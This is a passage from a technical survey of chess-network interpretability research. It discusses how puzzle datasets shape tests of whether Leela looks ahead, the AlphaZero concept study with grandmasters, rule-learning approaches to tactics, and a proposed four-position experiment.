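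The first step resembles filtering with Little Demon 2, but the two versions of AlphaZero are much closer in strength. The stronger one has an expected score of only about 61% against the other, so their disagreements are less likely to arise because the weaker version lacks basic chess knowledge. These disagreements still do not show that the stronger version calculates, because it may have learned a new pattern late in training.

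The concepts are not direct evidence of look-ahead either, because the external search supplies the lines and the network processes each position after the search has reached it. A concept direction can separate good lines from bad ones even if the network represents none of the later positions when it is given only the first.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues gave four grandmasters puzzles made from positions that fitted the concepts. All four were current or former holders of world championship titles, and *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each saw a different set of three or four concepts, in three phases that usually had four puzzles per concept. They first solved one set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally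 solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the average gain would still be more than twice its standard error.

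The results do not show that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to consider stranger moves. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero puzzles before taking the same final test would separate the two explanations. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants and the puzzles varied in difficulty.

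The scoring also differs from that of a Lichess puzzle. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The selection did not require every other move to be clearly worse, so a grandmaster who chose a nearly equal move would have been marked wrong.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, then retreated it to e3. In the main line, White later gives up the queen for two smaller pieces and stands better because the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king. Without that pawn move, White would be lost. A single pawn also decides whether the sacrifice works in the running example, where adding one on h6 spoils it.

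White sacrifices the queen only on the ninth move of this line, counting both sides' moves. Cruz's experiments suggest that Leela looks ahead no further than about the seventh. If Leela found the bishop move in a single run, it more likely recognized the value of provoking the pawn than followed the line to the queen sacrifice.

Some of the same researchers, including Tomašev, later worked on the generated puzzles, but Feng and colleagues based the reward on search statistics and did not try to generate positions that fit particular concepts. Combining the two methods could produce enough examples of a concept to test it with more players.

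### Three measures of difficulty

A puzzle can be hard for people, a weak network or a search program without being hard for all three. Each of the three puzzles below ranks hardest on a different measure; the figures are invented.

| Puzzle | Human rating | Probability from Little Demon 2 | Critical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight sacrifice leading to a short mate | 1700 | 3% | 4 |
| Natural pawn move that wins a long endgame | 1300 | 40% | 24 |
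| Long queen retreat that prepares an attack | 2200 | 15% | 9 |

People often overlook retreats, so the third puzzle has the highest rating. Little Demon 2 tends to give sacrifices a low probability. Stockfish needs the deepest search for the pawn move, although a player might choose it without seeing why it wins.

Feng and colleagues compared their counter-intuitiveness score with puzzle ratings on about 36,000 Lichess puzzles. The correlation was 0.34, or 0.29 when they compared only the rankings. A correlation of 0.34 means that a straight-line fit would explain about 12% of the variation in ratings. The score had almost no correlation with puzzles' popularity among users.

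Another score, which they rejected, had a higher rank correlation with ratings, 0.41. It gave lower values to captures, checks and positions where the solver was already in check, and did not use critical depth. So the score that best matched human judgements of counter-intuitiveness was not the one that best matched how often people fail. No comparable figures seem to exist for how critical depth relates to a weak network's move probabilities, but running Little Demon 2 on the same 36,000 puzzles would provide them.

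Critical depth is the most direct of the three measures of how much a program needs to search, but it does not show that a network needs to calculate. Leela may have learned a pattern for a combination that Stockfish finds only at depth 15. Recent versions of Stockfish also evaluate positions with a small neural network, so they may choose the right move at a low depth because of a learned pattern.

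The threshold of depth 7 is also close to the suggested limit of Leela's look-ahead, so a dataset of only counter-intuitive puzzles might miss the range in which Leela looks ahead most reliably. A better dataset would include puzzles with critical depths from about 3 to 15, matched by the probability that Little Demon 2 assigns to the first move. If patching the third move's square had less effect as the critical depth increased, solutions to deeper puzzles would probably depend more on patterns or on later moves.

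No study of a network's internal workings seems to have used generated puzzles as test positions yet. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all used Lichess puzzles, and neither Feng and colleagues nor Selkee and colleagues mention such an experiment. Selkee and colleagues have released their model, so other researchers could use it to generate groups of positions that share a first move but differ in the moves that follow.

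## What the idea of a tactic reveals and hides

The experiments on look-ahead all start from puzzles, and puzzles reflect chess players' assumptions about what there is to calculate. The table compares the rules used to build the main datasets.

| Dataset | Source | What makes a position hard | What makes the line forced | Must the network succeed? | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered puzzles, Jenner and colleagues | Lichess | Little Demon 2 gives the solver's moves a low probability | One winning move each turn, and a reply that Little Demon 2 finds obvious | Yes | Whether information about a known future move affects the present choice |
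| Seven-move puzzles, Cruz | Lichess | The same for the first move, with a looser limit | One winning move each turn, no rule for replies | On the first three moves | How far ahead such information reaches |
| Two-line puzzles, Cruz | Lichess | Hard for Little Demon 2 | One likely reply and one likely third move in each line | No, it must be undecided | Whether the network follows more than one line |
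| Forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues | Lichess | Little Demon 2 again | As in the filtered puzzles | It must fail after an earlier layer ranked the solution first | Whether look-ahead can be present and still lose out |
| Composed problems | Schwalbe | The composer's skill | One winning first move, any number of replies | No | Whether the network predicts a win when it finds the winning move |
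| Puzzles chosen by critical depth | Lichess, or a generator | Stockfish needs a deep search | The best move is clearly better than the second best | No | Whether effects weaken as the required search deepens |
| Concept positions | AlphaZero's games | Two versions of AlphaZero disagree | None | The stronger version supplies the answer | Whether people can learn a network's unnamed concepts |

Nobody seems to have used the last two sets to study look-ahead inside a network. None of the seven sets selects positions where the right decision is to refuse a tempting combination.

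### One winning move

When a puzzle has a single winning move, researchers know which continuation to look for, but the position is also guaranteed to contain a tactic that works. In a real game, a player spends much of her time finding out that an attractive sacrifice fails.

The corrupted positions that Jenner and colleagues made cannot be used to measure how often Leela plays an unsound combination. Each is a slightly altered puzzle in which the original winning move is supposed to fail, but their program kept a position only if Leela's probability for that move dropped below 10%. If Leela still sacrificed the knight after the sacrifice had stopped working, the program discarded the position.

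The rule also excludes positions with two ways to win. Filan suggested that Lichess might have a label for them, but Jenner doubted it because he thought the labels mostly describe motifs as people think of them.

### A forced reply

Requiring one obvious reply made the patching and probing experiments possible, but it removed most of what makes calculation difficult for people, who have to find an answer to each sensible defence.

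In an exact calculation, a first move is worth

min over replies (max over answers (value of the resulting position)).

The solver needs at least one good answer to every reply. Suppose again that Black could meet the knight's check in two equally good ways, one allowing a rook mate on h4 and the other a queen mate on g7. If Leela required an answer to both replies, interfering with either square should stop it from choosing the sacrifice, because Black would pick the reply that White could no longer answer. If Leela averaged over the replies, interfering with either square should partly weaken its preference for the sacrifice. If it followed only the reply to which it gave the highest probability, interference should matter just on the mating square for that reply.

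Jenner's informal test with two winning first moves covered the solver's side of this formula, where either move is enough. The opponent's side seems to be untested. The weak patching effects for the opponent's squares don't test it, because the puzzles were selected to have obvious replies.

### A sacrifice

Sacrifices are useful because, as Jenner and colleagues suggest, they may be harder for a small network, and because look-ahead effects are generally stronger in lines where the opponent captures the piece that just moved. These lines make up 83% of the filtered set.

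In all these lines, the second move captures the piece that made the first, so a different piece has to make the third. Strong players also often plan by picking a good square for a knight and working out a three-move route to it. A dataset made up mostly of lines with such captures contains few of these routes. Leela might represent a knight's route on its current square, on its destination or on every square where it stops, and these experiments would hardly show which.

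A sacrifice also makes it obvious that something is happening. A quiet preparatory move, such as a rook move that creates a threat for later, does not, and it usually leaves the opponent several possible replies. The filter would reject many quiet moves because of those replies, however much calculation the moves need.

### A mating finish

A line that ends in checkmate requires no judgement of the final position. A network that represents the rook on h4 giving check and the king having nowhere to go does not need to estimate whether White's remaining pieces are worth more than Black's.

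Most calculation ends less clearly than a mate does. A player looks four moves ahead, reaches a position where she has an extra pawn and a weak king, and has to judge whether it favors her. Since Cruz found that partly different heads matter in mating and non-mating lines, results from mates may not carry over to these cases.

Winning puzzles also put the solver on the attacking side. To defend, a player must work out the opponent's forcing lines and find the move that stops them. There is some evidence that Leela networks have components for this. Lin and colleagues found one in the newer BT4 network that responds to squares where the opposing queen threatens mate. In the position where BT4 undervalued an immediate mate, they also traced the network's use of the squares that a black rook on f7 defended. Both findings concern information that an experiment on the solver's next two landing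 squares would miss, though neither shows that the network calculates defensive lines several moves deep.

### A move identified by its landing square

Looking for future moves on their landing squares produced very specific predictions. In the running example, a researcher can predict before any intervention that h4 will matter more than other squares with no direct connection to the knight move or the altered piece.

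But some squares matter in a combination even though no piece lands on them. The rook's mate works only because the white queen guards g8. The square code for this line is 112, which doesn't include g8. If the information on g8 affects Leela's choice, the patching results will include g8 under "other squares", along with dozens of irrelevant squares.

Cruz did find one consistent effect in that leftover group. The importance of these squares rose in the last layer, and the rise usually came from the square of the move that Leela preferred in the corrupted position. This has a simple explanation in the policy head, but it shows that the group can contain squares with a definite chess meaning. Researchers could sort the squares by role, such as the king's escape squares and squares where a defender could block a check, and test each kind separately.

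Slow plans are harder to find this way. White may want to improve a knight and move both rooks to an open file, in any order. Since no particular move has to come third, damaging the network's representation of one square may have little effect, so a negative result would not show that the network has no plan.

### The case for and against starting from chess concepts

Researchers can use chess concepts to decide where to look before they see the results. If they searched every connection in Leela's attention heads for meaningful patterns, they would find many by chance. A recorded line of play narrows the search to a few connections, such as the one from h4 to g6. The prediction that these connections matter can fail, and it largely did for the opponent's squares and for the squares that pieces move from.

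The drawback is that the experiments mostly find mechanisms that resemble a line of analysis in a chess book. Leela may have such mechanisms and also do a great deal that doesn't resemble that kind of analysis.

A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. The network may lack the mechanism, another component may take over when researchers disable one, or the description may group together positions that the network handles differently. An experiment on Maia-3, the network that predicts people's moves, shows how much the description can matter.

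Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised this rating from 700 to 2500 and measured where in the network the important attention heads lay. He removed each of the 128 heads in turn and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average depth is

depth = Σ (layer × size of change) / Σ (size of change),

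with both sums running over all the heads. Deeper heads became more important for every kind of move he tested. To see which tactics stood out, he subtracted the shift for the best other move in the same position.

| Moves tested | Extra shift, in layers |
|---|---|
| Knight forks of king and queen, defined by code | 0.51 |
| Lichess theme "fork" | 0.20 |
| Lichess theme "mate in two" | 0.10 |
| Lichess theme "sacrifice" | 0.01 |

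The narrow definition of a fork gives an effect two and a half times as large as the Lichess label. For sacrifices, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.06, so there is no clear effect. In Leela, however, the line in which the opponent captures the moved piece gives the strongest evidence of look-ahead. These two results are compatible because they come from different networks and Litman measured depth of computation, not look-ahead. But a researcher who had only the second and last rows of the table might have concluded that tactics have little effect on the depth of Maia-3's computation.

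Chess concepts are therefore well suited to showing that a network has a mechanism, but they are a poor basis for claiming that it lacks one or for estimating how much of its play a mechanism explains.

### Tactics defined by machine

Having a program learn or find tactics reduces the dependence on human labels. Two papers on learning tactics as explicit rules went online in October 2026, but the work is older. One has a 2022 copyright notice, and the other cites nothing later than 2023.

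Both use inductive logic programming, in which a program receives examples, counterexamples and background facts, and searches for a rule that covers the examples but not the counterexamples. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) turned seven patterns, including forks, pins and checks, into rules that suggest moves. An earlier program called PAL had learned these patterns by slightly altering example positions, which a person then labelled as further examples or counterexamples.

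Krishnan and Martens tested the rules on 325,830 positions from Lichess games. They measured coverage, the share of positions in which a rule applies, and divergence, which is roughly how much worse the suggested moves are than an engine's choices:

divergence = average over positions of Σ error(i) / log₂(1 + i).

Here error(i) is the gap in evaluation between the engine's best move and the rule's i-th suggestion, with at most three suggestions per position. With Stockfish searching one move deep, all seven rules did worse than random moves. The fork rule, for example, scored 676 and random moves scored 328, where a higher score is worse. When the comparison was with Maia-1100, a network that imitates beginners, five of the seven rules did better than random moves, so the authors concluded that the tactics resemble a beginner's play.

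The comparison with Stockfish may make the rules look worse than they are. Divergence adds up the errors of a rule's suggestions, and the baseline apparently suggests only one move. A rule that always made three suggestions, each as bad as a random move, would score about 2.13 times the baseline, or 699. The fork rule's score of 676 may therefore mean that its suggestions are about as good as random ones.

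Even on this more charitable reading, a tactic's shape is weak evidence of whether it works. The fork rule applies in 32% of positions and the check rule in 45%, and in most of those positions the move presumably achieves nothing. The check rule applies to the knight move in the running example, and would still apply if there were a pawn on h6.

The rules also cover only one move ahead. Krishnan and Martens illustrate this weakness with an example in which White's knight captures a pawn or piece on b4, Black's rook captures on c7, and only then can the knight fork king and rook from d5. No rule matches the starting position because the fork doesn't exist yet.

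Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) learned rules from 1,297 moves by beginners and tested them on 100 more in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*. The rules imitated the beginners better than random moves did, as judged with Stockfish. The paper's example of a fork requires only that the moved piece attack two opposing pieces, so it too covers forks that lose the forking piece.

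Neither paper examines what happens inside a network, but such rules could improve the selection of puzzles. Nobody knows exactly which patterns Little Demon 2 has learned. With a library of explicit one-move rules, researchers could identify which rules suggest the solution and which suggest a different move. Rules learned from beginners would be especially suitable because they should include common mistakes.

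Lin and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They first broke BT4's computation into components and looked at the squares where each was most active. They then gave some of the components a chess meaning and wrote a rule to check each meaning. Precision in the table is the share of a component's active squares that fit the rule. Recall is the share of squares that fit the rule where the component is active.

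| Meaning given to the component | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| A square that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A square where an opposing rook or queen could give check, reachable within two moves | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| A square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The third component is close to what the look-ahead experiments were designed to find, though on the opponent's side. In the running example, the equivalent for White would mark h4 as a square where the rook could give check. Its rule refers to reachable squares and blocking pieces, which a network could learn without following any line of play. A network can therefore have information about a future move's square without looking ahead, and the test is whether it uses that information in the right positions.

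This method finds components without relying on puzzle themes, but people still use human concepts to interpret them. The published list includes only components that somebody could describe in chess terms. The low recall for mate threats means the description covers many squares where the component is inactive. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the network splitting a broad idea among several components.

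### The closest existing controls

Litman separated a tactic from its components more fully than the look-ahead studies did. He took real knight forks of a king and queen and moved the targets so that the same knight move attacked only the king, only the queen, or two other pieces. He checked that each position was legal and that nothing could capture the knight.

| What the knight attacks | Shift in depth from rating 700 to 2500, in layers |
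|---|---|
| King and queen | 0.86 |
| King only | 0.40 |
| Queen only | 0.34 |
| Two other pieces | 0.56 |

The full fork produced a larger shift than either the check or the attack on the queen alone, so neither fully explains it. For pawns, though, a fork and a simple check gave indistinguishable results. In the original positions, he also compared the fork with the quiet move and the blunder that the network ranked highest. This kept the board the same and changed only the move under study. The blunders became less likely as the rating rose, yet the heads that mattered for them still moved deeper, so growing confidence in a move can't be the whole explanation.

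These controls show how to separate a tactic into its parts, but every fork in the set is safe for the forking piece. The set has no matching position in which the fork looks just as good but fails because of what happens two moves later.

### A proposed four-position test

The proposed design below would add that comparison to the running example. No published study seems to have run it in full. Stockfish would have to confirm the evaluation of every position, since the changes may have side effects.

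1. **The sacrifice wins.** Add a black bishop on a3, where it can't interfere. White still plays the knight to g6, the pawn captures, and the rook mates on h4.
2. **The sacrifice fails.** Put the same bishop on c1 instead. If the diagonal is clear, it can answer the rook's check by moving to h6, between the rook and the king. The material is the same as in the first position.
3. **The same squares, but no tactic.** Move the black king to the other side of the board and put a black knight on g6. White's knight captures it, the pawn recaptures, and the rook can go to h4 on the newly opened file. The three landing squares are the same, but this is an ordinary exchange.
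4. **A quiet move wins.** Put the white knight on g5, where it guards h7, and arrange the other pieces so that moving the rook to h4 creates an unstoppable threat to take on h7 with mate. Little Demon 2 should give this move about the same probability as the knight sacrifice in the first position.

In each position, researchers would measure the log odds the network gives the move in question. They would then run the network again while blocking the information that the rook heads move from the future square, which is h4 in the first three positions and h7 in the fourth. This intervention needs no corrupted position, so it works the same way in all four.

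| Position | Look-ahead | Multi-move patterns | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice wins | Leela sacrifices, and blocking h4 makes this much less likely | The same | Leela may sacrifice because the move gives check, and blocking h4 changes little |
| Sacrifice fails | Leela refuses, even if this defence is rare in its training games | Leela refuses if the defence is common in training, and sacrifices if it is rare | Leela sacrifices about as readily as in the first position |
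| Same squares, no tactic | Leela exchanges knights, and blocking h4 changes little because the exchange is sound anyway | Leela exchanges, and h4 matters little because the pattern around the king is missing | Leela exchanges because the trade is even, and h4 matters little |
| Quiet move wins | Leela finds the move, and blocking h7 makes it much less likely | Leela finds the move only if the attack is a familiar one, and then h7 matters too | Leela gives the move a low probability because it neither checks nor captures, and h7 matters little |

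Of the four positions, the filtered puzzles are built to supply only the first, which can't separate look-ahead from multi-move patterns. The second can if researchers vary the defence. Besides the bishop's block, a black knight could guard h4, or a distant black piece could pin the rook to White's king so that the rook can't leave d4. Researchers would count how often each defence occurs in Leela's training games. If Leela relies on stored patterns, its mistakes should rise steeply as the defences become rarer. Mistakes could also rise somewhat with look-ahead, because a network that looks ahead may still fail to predict an unusual reply. The comparison would therefore be a matter of degree and wouldn't give a definite answer.

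All three explanations predict a small effect in the third position, so it serves as a check on the method. A large effect there would suggest that the rook heads respond to any capture followed by a rook move to h4, regardless of its purpose. The fourth position tests whether the mechanism extends beyond sacrifices. If Leela found the quiet move but blocking h7 had no effect, researchers should first check whether they had chosen the wrong square, since Black has several possible replies and Leela may store the threat elsewhere.

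The first two positions also allow a measurement that discounts general damage. Let

D = log odds of the sacrifice when it wins − log odds when it fails.

If Leela gives the sacrifice 80% in the first position and 5% in the second, D is about 4.3. If blocking h4 lowers these figures to 10% and 4%, D falls to about 1.0, so Leela has lost most of its ability to tell the positions apart. If blocking h4 only made the sacrifice less likely in general, both log odds would fall by a similar amount and D would stay near 4.3.

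A single family of four positions proves little. With 400 families, a rate near 50% would be uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Researchers should use Stockfish, not Leela, to determine which near-copies are failures, and should keep them in the dataset whatever Leela plays. The link from h4 to g6 in head L12H12 shouldn't be the measure of success, because Cruz found that this head can connect the squares of the recorded line even when Leela rates another move higher.

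The fourth position would be the hardest to produce in large numbers. Few quiet moves win by force and leave only one follow-up, and even fewer match a given sacrifice in difficulty. The puzzle generator that lets users fix some pieces and the first move could supply candidates, though most would probably fail Stockfish's check.
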